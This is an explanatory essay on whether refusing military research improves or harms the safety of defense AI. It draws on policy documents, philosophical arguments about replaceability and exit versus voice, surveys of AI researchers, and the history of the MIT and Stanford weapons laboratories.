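# How refusing military research affects the safety of defense AI

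## Who refuses military work, and what safety means for military AI

Some universities, scientific conferences, researchers and companies decline to do military work, or to publish or sell it. The practice is older than computers, but artificial intelligence has made it more important, because civilian firms and laboratories build much of what armed forces now want. In 2018 Google decided to leave Project Maven, an image-analysis project of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), and in 2026 it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. People disagree about which decision did more for safety. Those who think refusal slows the work and marks a limit will favor the decision to leave Maven, while those who think it pushes military AI toward builders with fewer critics will favor the 2026 agreement. Both arguments depend on what "refusal" and "safety" mean, and people use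 both words loosely.

### Kinds of refusal

Refusal means any decision by a university, venue, profession, company or individual not to do, host, publish or sell military work. Refusal within academia is called academic exclusion. The kinds of refusal differ a lot in what they withhold from a military.

| Refusal of | Who typically refuses | What the military loses | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
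| Funding | A university or one research group | Projects it would have paid for | Whatever the group publishes anyway |
| Secret research on campus | A university | Classified work by staff and students on site | Unclassified projects, and secret work at separate laboratories |
| Publication | A conference or journal | A public outlet and its expert readers | The research itself |
| Employment | An individual, or a profession acting together | Particular people | The job, if someone else will take it |
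| Sale | A company | A product and the engineers who maintain it | Rival products and freely downloadable models |
| Particular uses | A company that does sell | The forbidden uses, if the terms hold | Every other use |

Refusing military funding has less effect in AI than in most fields. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small. Many of the military systems it surveys rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge. A research group can therefore reject every defense grant and still supply methods that military systems use. A conference that rejects a weapons paper doesn't reduce the project's staff or funding, but it does deprive the project of readers who might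 have found its mistakes.

A company's refusal to sell has more effect when its product is harder to replace. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over Maven. It also reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI all once banned military use of their models and have since dropped the bans.

Under conditional supply, a company does military work but forbids particular uses. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" (also called "all lawful purposes"), and it responded with coercive measures that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called unprecedented. The White House's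 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, then directed agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. Companies can still decline to sell under these rules, but they will find it much harder to sell while keeping a veto over how their models are used.

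### What military AI covers

Military AI ranges from logistics software to autonomous weapons. The US military was already using a planning program in the 1990s to organize the transport of people and supplies. Armed forces now also use AI to forecast equipment maintenance and run war games. Maven began as image analysis, using neural networks to recognize and classify possible targets in masses of battlefield data. Targeting support software goes further, merging satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage to help officers decide what to strike. The Belfer Center's examples are Palantir's MetaConstellation in Ukraine and Israel's Lavender and Gospel. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has some ability to do this.

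Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 such systems from public data for 2019 to 2024, including command software, aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels from nine countries. They report that 14 were already deployed: four command systems, six aerial drones, three ground vehicles and, at sea, only the American Ghost Fleet of surface vessels.

The term "military AI" covers even truck scheduling, but most objectors mean targeting and autonomous weapons, and the boundaries of those categories are also unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a field with no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons." Part of the problem is that some attack drones switch between waiting for a human's approval and acting on their own, depending on the mission.

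### Three parts of safety

Safety for military AI has three parts: freedom from accidents and errors, protection against unlawful or reckless use, and avoidance of unintended escalation. It needs its own definition because a civilian product is safe, roughly, if it does not hurt people, and weapons are made to hurt people.

Errors are the part of safety that engineers know best. AI models are often brittle: their performance drops sharply when conditions differ from those in their training data, sometimes in ways that would not trouble a person. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Operators may not notice the failure, because they cannot easily see why the model made its choice and may trust it too much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that developers who keep tuning a system in the one place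 where they test it can make it worse in places that its training data covered but no field trial did.

Unlawful or reckless use needs no malfunction. A commander can aim an accurate weapon at people whom the laws of war protect, or accept far more civilian deaths than the military gain could justify. A government can turn a good surveillance tool on its own citizens. Much official language about AI safety passes over this part. The White House defines reliability as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and a system can meet that standard in the middle of a war crime. (The same memorandum does separately require that AI operate within the law.)

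One risk of military AI is escalation between states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed system that patrols a tense border, mistakes warning shots for an attack, and fires back or advises soldiers to. The Belfer Center worries that if machines speed up military decisions, diplomats will have less time to stop a crisis. An enemy might also provoke an AI system's errors on purpose. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, so that allies would close their bases to American forces.

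A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm overall. In a hypothetical example, a targeting program proposes 50 strikes a week and gets 10% of them wrong. The officers who check its proposals catch half of the mistakes, which leaves 50 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 2.5, wrongful strikes a week. Engineers then cut the error rate to 2%. Commanders, pleased with the improvement, expand the program's use to 500 proposals a week. The officers now have a tenth of the time to check each one and catch only 10% of the mistakes. That leaves 500 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 9, wrongful strikes a week, more than three times as many as before.

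At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. If commanders hold the number of strikes steady, though, better accuracy saves lives, and the Belfer Center describes systems built to pause an attack when they detect civilians. However, an outside expert who helps with accuracy has no control over the number of strikes or the other factors that determine how many people die, which the military decides.

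### Who can examine a military system

Military AI needs scrutiny, meaning examination by people who can find its faults, are independent of its builder, and can get their findings acted on. Few examiners meet all three conditions, in large part because of secrecy.

When an official classifies material as confidential, secret or top secret, only people who have a matching clearance and need the material for their work may see it. Some of this secrecy protects lives, since an enemy who knows how a targeting model fails can make it fail. But in an October 2026 memo, the Pentagon itself blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

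The builder of a military AI system knows it best but is not independent. Secrecy can also limit what the builder knows, because engineers without clearances may never learn how the system behaved in the field.

Operational testers run official trials under conditions close to real use. In the United States, a dedicated Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees those trials for major programs. Classification only slightly limits what the testers can see, but it prevents them from showing outsiders the detailed results that would let anyone check their judgment or press for a fix.

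Cleared review gives independent experts access to the secret material. Secrecy shrinks the pool of experts because the government decides who gets a clearance. The government also decides which questions they receive. Cleared reviewers lose their main leverage in a dispute because they cannot publish the evidence if officials ignore them.

Legislators can demand answers and change the law. Gallego sent the Pentagon a letter with six questions, including how it would prevent friendly fire and whether its autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to civilian harm. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. But secrecy prevents open debate, because members who learn something in a classified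 briefing cannot repeat it to voters. Auditors who work for Congress can make more public than one might expect. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a review of Pentagon AI projects, including weapons for target recognition. Officials told its auditors that the projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. This was real public scrutiny, but checking whether projects follow guidelines falls short of examining a model closely to find where it fails.

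Courts can compel evidence unless the government persuades a judge that disclosure would endanger national security. In the leading American case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died aboard, because the plane had carried secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, the families learned that the Air Force had not made changes to the aircraft that were meant to prevent engine fires.

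Journalists depend on leaks and on what officials will confirm, which can be very little. When a reporter asked which weapons had gone through the Pentagon's review of autonomous systems, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on "any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Open researchers lose the most. Open review lets anyone scrutinize a system using published work, but a classified system has no published model, data or test results to examine. Researchers can still study the civilian models that military ones are built from. This is useful, but it tells them little about what happened after the military retrained the model and connected it to a weapon.

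Each kind of refusal therefore removes a different kind of review. Secret projects can be reviewed only by people with security clearance, so they lose potential reviewers when scientists refuse secret work. A conference that rejects military papers gives up open review of work that its authors were willing to show.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current text, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each shot. The official position when the revision was released was that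 it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. Before development, they check, among other things, that the design limits an attack to the time and area the commander intended, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that a test plan exists. Before fielding, they check the results of testing under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and confirm that the military can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The checklists explicitly cover errors and lawfulness, but neither includes escalation between states.

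Many systems don't need senior review. The directive exempts certain defensive weapons that a human supervises, such as those that protect a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found, tracked and ranked those targets first. Exempt weapons must still pass testing. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Software that proposes targets all day for an officer to approve may therefore need no senior review. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects to that gap. Its *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the whole software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

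Outsiders take no part in the process. A working group advises the senior officials, and all its members must be federal employees or active-duty service members.

In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the rule to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, as part of a policy that includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego's letter responded to that order; he feared that a hurried rewrite would cut back testing and human judgment. The deadline was September 3, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since then, so the January 2023 version remains the public rule. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new policy will stay secret.

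## The argument that refusal backfires and the argument that it restrains

The Pentagon reviews its autonomous weapons without outsiders, so an expert who worries about those weapons has few ways to affect them other than working on them or refusing to. Most arguments about which is better concern consequences, but a few do not. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Forge holds that a moral person does not do weapons research at all, while Galliott thinks a blanket ban is too crude and would have unintended effects. What happens after a refusal affects the choice only for people who reject Forge's view.

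### The case that refusal backfires

In June 2018, the month Google announced that it would leave Maven, Gregory Allen wrote in Nature that "such recusals create a great moral hazard" (*AI researchers should help with some military work*, 2018). Allen, who had led a study of AI for the US intelligence community, thought that armed forces would adopt AI as inevitably as they had adopted electricity, and that they would need talented researchers, including Google's, to help them behave ethically.

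Economists use "moral hazard" for a situation in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the losses, as when insured drivers get careless. Allen used the term more loosely, presumably to mean that refusers avoid moral responsibility while other people live with the result. Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, used the same phrase about Google that month, but he was referring to the deaths of American troops whom the company's technology might have saved.

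Ketra Schmitt, editor-in-chief of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, makes a gentler version of the argument in her editorial *Ethical Defense Research?* (2025). If researchers who could work on defense stay away because they find it too messy or immoral, she asks, "Who is left in the room?" She argues that defense agencies without critics will feel far less pressure to change, though she admits that her hope of steering them is optimistic and "perhaps naïve". The editorial is mostly about scholars who study the ethics, law and social effects of technology, and Schmitt notes that they can do this without military money. Her claim is therefore easier to defend than Allen's but narrower, since an engineer can refuse to build a weapon and still take part in the discussion she wants.

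Between them, these versions rest on four premises:

- The work continues without the refusers.
- It moves to places where fewer people examine it.
- Less examined systems are less safe.
- The refusers would have had influence had they stayed.

Every version of the argument that refusal backfires depends on the work continuing. Refusal can then do harm in two ways. One is displacement, in which someone else carries on the work in a place with less scrutiny. The other is selection, in which the people most worried about the work leave, changing who does it. Selection can do harm even if the project never moves and the same officials test it.

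### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers use the term "replaceability" for the premise that the work will continue even if one person refuses to do it. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job. Glover thinks anyone who judges actions by their results will find this excuse hard to dismiss.

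The usual retort, "What if everybody did that?", doesn't work very well. Glover, borrowing from the philosopher David Lyons, replies that the scientist is proposing only that people may take a job building chemical weapons when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. If everybody followed that rule, the same weapons would get built.

Glover's argument from the side effects of refusing is stronger. A scientist who turns the job down can do something useful instead. Refusing on principle also makes weapons work a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover considers the alternative of taking the job and working as slowly as possible without getting fired, but he thinks that so much deception would be hard to confine to one part of a person's life. He concedes that an obscure scientist with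 a large family and no other prospects may have little reason of this kind to refuse.

Replacement is also more complicated than the slogan suggests because one replacement leads to another, as Todd (2012) points out in a thesis on career choice. Suppose a missile engineer takes over the AI project that a university researcher refused. The AI project continues, but the missile project now needs an engineer. If the replacement comes from an advertising company instead, no other military project loses anyone.

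A company that declines to bid for a military contract may also leave the buyer with a higher price and fewer systems, even though a rival wins. The same reasoning applies to arms sales. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* examines an argument politicians use to defend selling weapons to oppressive regimes, namely that the victims are no worse off than they would be without the sale. That can be false, because an additional seller may push down the price, so that the regime buys more.

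A deeper objection is that replaceability excuses too much. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre argues that the reasoning has no moral limit, because it would let someone work for the Nazis provided they did the job less well than the next candidate. MacAskill (2014), a defender of replaceability, treats making a difference as one important moral consideration among others. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the factual premise that somebody else will do the work if one person refuses. We can check whether that happened in past cases, and Google's departure from Maven is an obvious place to start.

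### Scrutiny after the work has moved

The premise that refused work goes somewhere less examined can fail when the work would have been classified anyway, since refusing it takes nothing away from open review. The replacement might even get more official testing than a commercial product that the military bought in a hurry. Still, a secret program needs cleared reviewers, and it will have trouble finding independent ones if most of the good scientists in the field refuse to be involved. The weapons laboratories that American universities gave up are a test of this.

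Systems examined by fewer people are not necessarily less safe. Ten testers with the actual weapon and a realistic trial may find more faults than a thousand readers of a paper would, and an enemy can also use a published fault. The best reply is that official testers need to know what to look for. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in 2018 that military AI had no settled public standards for safety or ethics, and that a company could not assume the military had fully assessed the risks. Without agreed standards, everyone in a small group can miss the same problem for years. How much outsiders would add depends on what open review finds in practice.

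A different objection to the premise that refusers would have had influence is that the military would have influenced them instead. Widder's *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examines Pentagon grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023 and concludes that even calls for "basic research" enlist academics in a warfighting agenda. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) points out that some calls openly favored proposals that would train students for the defense workforce. Companies face pressure too. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a user's request. A supplier might talk the Pentagon out of such a demand, but the Pentagon clearly has its own preferences about how the tool should behave.

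Schmitt could answer that researchers can have influence without controlling policy. She singles out an article on engineers' duty to tell policymakers what weapons can really do, in a field full of hype, and calls this duty perhaps the most compelling reason for ethically minded researchers to stay involved. An insider who honestly reports that a targeting model doesn't work contributes to safety, even with no say over whom the military targets. The record of outside experts who took part should show how often anyone listened to them.

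### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this choice its standard vocabulary in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice), and each response can interfere with the other. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that Hirschman wanted to know why Nigeria's railways did so badly against competition from trucks. The businesses most likely to complain loudly had quickly switched to trucks, and the managers didn't much mind the lost revenue because the railways were state-owned and subsidized. So neither the departures nor complaints put much pressure on the managers to improve.

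Like those railways, a military loses no income when a researcher walks away, because legislators set its budget. The departure may also rid it of a critic. Together, these are a good theoretical reason to worry about which researchers remain.

But people can leave publicly. Hirschman thought the hippies of his day came close to voice by dropping out so conspicuously, because they seemed to want to influence the society they were rejecting. A public letter with thousands of signatures comes close to voice in the same way, but a professor quietly letting a grant deadline pass does not.

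Being able to leave can also make complaints more effective. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reply to Hirschman, leaders should respond to unhappy members both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible, and problems arise when leaving is possible but hard. A foreign student whose visa depends on the laboratory is in that position, unlike a senior AI researcher with several job offers, who can leave easily. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who favor refusal, accept that students and junior researchers run risks that tenured professors don't.

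Researchers who refuse military work can still speak about it. After more than 2,400 AI researchers pledged not to build autonomous weapons, the military analyst Paul Scharre argued that they should also explain the technology's limits to policymakers and officers, as Knight (2018) reported. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want researchers to take a leading role in arms control research, which someone who has never worked on a weapon can do. The backfire argument therefore holds only if working inside adds something to what an informed outsider could achieve. It probably does for classified systems, because outsiders cannot see them.

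### The case that refusal restrains

Restraint means that refusal actually reduces, delays or narrows military work. Supporters of refusal describe five ways this could happen, and their argument needs only one of them to work, as long as the gain is larger than any damage from displacement and selection.

The most direct way refusal can restrain defense AI is by withholding scarce talent. An essay in War on the Rocks about a protest at Microsoft observed that technology employees have some clout because innovation depends on their unusual skills. But Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that cost-cutting and layoffs have weakened employees' position, and that companies think AI may replace engineers. Talent may still be scarce in narrow specialties, where a project can depend on a handful of people.

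Refusal may also delay a weapon. A year's delay is very useful if legislators use it to write rules or testers use it to catch up. If nobody does anything, the same weapon arrives a year later, perhaps in more of a rush, and a rival country may have used the year better. Supporters of refusal can answer that agreements between states take time and are much easier to reach before armies depend on a weapon. Physicists' refusal to work on missile defense in the 1980s is a test of whether refusal causes any delay at all.

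Stigma works more slowly. Glover describes "spirals", in which each person's choice affects the next person's: when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. Refusals might spread through a profession in the same way. But stigma deters only people who care what their colleagues think, so it may leave the work to the less scrupulous. One way to limit this is to stigmatize practices instead of people. In *Quantum scientists for disarmament* (2026), a group of physicists distance themselves from military applications of their field but welcome colleagues with military funding into the debate. Another way is to stigmatize one kind of weapon and leave the rest of defense research alone, as biologists did with germ weapons.

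People gain bargaining power by threatening to refuse, and they usually lose it if they carry out the threat. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit employees with helping to force Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. Companies can try to pressure governments in the same way, and the public may sympathize. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% of 1,976 American adults thought technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. However, a government can retaliate in ways that an ordinary customer can't, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

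Finally, refusal could restrain the military by denying it the respectability that researchers lend. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia argue that even basic research with military money makes the relationship between universities and armed forces seem normal. For most individuals, a skeptic is probably right that an organization with the Pentagon's budget can manage without a professor's approval, and that refusers are mostly protecting their own reputations. Famous scientists may have more influence when a government needs public consent, and the 1957 declaration by physicists in Göttingen is a test case.

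### A hundred teams or one

Two imagined cases show how much the effect of refusing depends on the number of people who can do the work. In the first, a hundred teams could build a targeting program, and 20 of them are careful enough to insist on extra testing. The military picks a team at random. If one careful team refuses, the chance that a careful team gets the contract falls only from 20% to 19.2% (19 in 99). If all 20 refuse, the chance falls to zero and the military still gets its program, which is the worst outcome here, unless the other 80 teams refuse too.

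Staying may not help much either. The military can replace a careful team that insists on six more months of tests with any of 99 others, so the team will win only the arguments in which the military gives up little.

If only one team can do the work and it refuses, there is no program until the military trains another team, which might take three years. The team could also agree to do the work under conditions, which the military would have to take seriously. Once a second team is available, the first can no longer delay the program or insist on its conditions, and the new team may make mistakes that the first would have avoided.

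The backfire argument works only if refusers are easy to replace as builders but hard to replace as critics. These conditions are in tension, but they can both be true, for example when many engineers can train a model but few know how such models fail. The restraint argument assumes that refusers are so skilled that the work suffers without them, in which case its safety may suffer too. Neither argument's assumption about replacing builders holds for all of military AI, since many companies today can train a model to find vehicles in drone footage but only a few can build a leading general-purpose model.

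### A small model of the trade-off

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the harm from a system equals the number of times a military uses it multiplied by its fault rate. Refusal cuts use by a share *c* and raises the fault rate by a share *d*. Total harm then changes by the factor

(1 − *c*)(1 + *d*).

Suppose a military uses a system 1,000 times a year and a harmful fault occurs in 5% of uses, or 50 times. If refusal cuts use by 10%, to 900, but raises the fault rate by a fifth, to 6%, there will be 54 harmful faults, an increase of 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

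Refusal breaks even when the factor equals 1, which happens at *c* = *d*/(1 + *d*).

| Rise in the fault rate (*d*) | Cut in use needed to break even (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

With a hundred willing teams, *c* is close to zero, so even a small rise in faults makes refusal harmful. If only one team can do the work, *c* is 100% until another can. Delay is harder to account for because its effect depends on when the military retires the system. If a system would have served for ten years, a one-year delay cuts its use by 10% if the military retires it on the original date, but *c* is zero if it still serves the full ten years.

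The model leaves out misuse, which can change the result. Suppose half of the harm comes from faults and half from commanders who deliberately use a working system against people they should not attack. If refusal doesn't change the commanders' conduct, a 20% rise in faults adds only 10% to the harm per use. With the same 10% cut in use, total harm is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so refusal slightly reduces it. A critic could reasonably object that selection might also bring in people who tolerate more misuse.

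It also treats use and faults as independent, but they often aren't, as when commanders expand a targeting program because it has become more accurate. It leaves out foreign rivals, and if one country's restraint lets another win a war or start one, the count of faults is a very poor measure of the result. It also leaves out whatever would replace the system. Commanders might hit the same targets with older, less precise weapons. Mistakes also differ in severity, and a single one on a tense border could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

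### What AI specialists say they would do

The selection effect depends on who would leave. The best surveys are several years old and suggest that this varies greatly with the type of work.

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of AI professionals at American companies by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In the spring of 2020, CSET emailed about 4,000 of them and received 160 responses, a rate of 4%. Asked about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% of respondents were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative, including only 7% who were extremely negative.

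The survey included an experiment in which each person read about one hypothetical contract. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle, 42% were willing. The gap is wide, though both groups were small.

Respondents who already felt positive about Pentagon work were more likely to see the chance to influence the Pentagon as a benefit, so those who believe in changing it from within may need the least persuading to do the work. Just over 40% of respondents said they would be more willing to do Pentagon work if the Pentagon made a stronger commitment to safety, which means the military can affect who leaves.

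Researchers at the top of the field looked more hostile, at least to weapons. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people with papers at two leading AI conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Asked about other researchers in their country, 58% strongly opposed their working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools and 6% on military logistics. Google's decision to leave Maven had the support of 59%, while 9% opposed it.

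If their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to. Losing that many people would be serious for almost any laboratory, but people who object don't always resign. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Maven, while press reports at the time put resignations at a little more than a dozen, according to Stanford CIS. Neither survey tested whether the objectors were better than their colleagues at finding faults, which the selection argument depends on.

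A larger survey by the RAND Corporation in 2021 had similar results to CSET's. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that RAND had 1,178 respondents, mostly software engineers, but a response rate of just 1.1%. Most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. Both surveys had such low response rates that people with strong feelings in one direction could easily have skewed the results.

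All three surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and there is little newer evidence about specialists. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) provides the best of it, from interviews with AI firms. Nearly all the interviewees raised ethics, but none called military use an absolute deal breaker for their firm. One said the firm would probably refuse to build something "of a uniquely military capability". The study concludes that ethical concerns probably won't limit the Pentagon's access to commercial technology much. For most military AI, this supports displacement over restraint, although a firm's willingness to sell doesn't show how many of its engineers would quit.

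## Weapons laboratories that American universities gave up

During the Vietnam War, MIT and Stanford each gave up a large laboratory that did secret military work. The backfire argument assumes that refused work continues and that it moves somewhere with less scrutiny. Both assumptions can be tested against what happened to these laboratories. MIT kept a second military laboratory, whose later history shows how much scrutiny a university provides when it stays involved.

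### MIT's missile guidance laboratory

The engineer Charles Stark Draper founded MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory in the 1930s. It specialized in inertial guidance, which steers a missile without any outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it. Gyroscopes measure changes in the missile's direction, accelerometers measure changes in its velocity, and a computer uses these measurements and the starting point to calculate where the missile is. The laboratory designed guidance for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon submarine missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. At the height of Apollo it had more than 2,000 employees, half of them on NASA contracts, according to its own anniversary history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). The Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other big military laboratory, accounted for almost 70% of the $176 million that MIT spent on research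 in fiscal 1969, according to Time's *Universities*.

On March 4, 1969, MIT students and faculty stopped their research to protest military work. They mainly opposed the Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads and which they thought would speed up the arms race. The organizers demanded a halt to all research on tactical and strategic weapons. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, rejected the demand and instead appointed a 22-member panel led by William Pounds, the dean of MIT's business school.

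Many of the activists wanted MIT to keep its laboratories and convert them to peaceful work. The panel, whose members included the linguist and antiwar activist Noam Chomsky, also recommended keeping both. Forty years later, in the MIT interview *William F. Pounds* (2009), Pounds recalled that the members had agreed for almost opposite reasons. Some thought the work served the country. Others thought it was evil, but expected that if MIT dropped it, someone else would do it "under the cover of darkness", with less supervision. So opponents of weapons research were making the backfire argument almost fifty years before Google left Maven.

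*In the Public Interest*, a report by an MIT faculty committee (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), lists the panel's four recommendations: more civilian projects, closer ties between the laboratories and teaching, less secrecy, and a standing committee to oversee both laboratories. The panel also wanted the laboratories to refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. Time reported that every member thought Poseidon had become too close to a finished weapon for a university laboratory, but that they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members defended that project because such aircraft could speed up travel between cities, while Chomsky argued that governments would mainly use them to put down rebellions.

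Conversion also needed money. Draper, who stepped down as director that October, suggested that a lack of funding for civilian projects would drive some researchers away, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969). Activists then obtained a private memo from Draper's successor, Charles Miller, about a $1 million Ford Foundation grant for converting the laboratories. They said it proved that the plan was a fraud, and Miller replied that they had completely misread it, according to Sternhell's *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (1969). An account on the website Science and Revolution quotes Miller's memo as calling conversion a "misleading illusion". The grant was less than 1% of what the two laboratories spent in a year.

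By the time Draper stepped down, MIT's governing board had adopted a rule against new work on the design and development of weapons meant for operational use. The new standing committee, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", had to check every research proposal from both laboratories against the rule. The Instrumentation Laboratory was about to propose designing the guidance for Trident I, the Navy's next submarine missile, but doubts about whether the rule allowed this delayed the proposal. In May 1970 Johnson announced that the laboratory could not do its work under the rule and that MIT would part with it. The laboratory became a separate division with its own board, and on July 1, 1973, an independent nonprofit company, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory.

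MIT's rule allowed research that might lead to weapons but not responsibility for a finished one. The Navy wanted the same team to design a guidance system, test it in flight and support it in service. Paul Dow, who ran the laboratory's guidance programs, said this meant that engineers "know they're going to be called to account if there are problems". Designers also learn about a system's faults by maintaining it, and a university that hands over its designs early loses that chance. MIT's rule therefore drew the line in an odd place for safety, though this argument won't persuade someone who objects to the missile itself.

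### What became of the guidance work

In 1971, while the laboratory was still formally part of MIT, the Navy made it responsible for Trident I's guidance. The missile first flew in 1977 and entered service in 1979. The laboratory also designed guidance for Trident II and for the Air Force's MX, which carried up to ten warheads and was accurate enough to attack an enemy's nuclear forces. Its staff and revenue grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s. The military share of its work presumably rose as Apollo ended, although NASA still hired it to work on the Space Shuttle.

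In 1988 the laboratory still had slightly over 2,000 full-time employees, but by 1995 it had 1,104. Trident II's development was over, the Cold War had ended, and a new law made it harder for agencies to give the laboratory contracts without competition. Cuts in military spending shrank the laboratory far more than the protests had.

Pounds said that after the separation "things went on almost just the same", and MIT's students and professors kept working with the laboratory. By 1998, according to Morgan and colleagues, 725 MIT graduate students had completed degrees while doing research there.

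This case is strong evidence that refused work continues, but it is unusual because MIT refused the work while its engineers kept doing it. The laboratory kept its staff, equipment and all of its government contracts, so the Navy never had to find a replacement. The Navy would have had a much bigger problem if a few hundred guidance specialists had refused to work on Trident. The case also provides little evidence about selection, because mostly the same people went on doing the same work.

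### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford created the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do commercial research for industry in the region. It lost money until a new director went after military contracts. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that by 1965 SRI got 82% of its revenue from government contracts and that 78% of this government money was military, so about 64% of its revenue was military. By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with Stanford's 1,000 faculty members. SRI's projects included studies of chemical weapons and of surveillance for fighting insurgents in Thailand.

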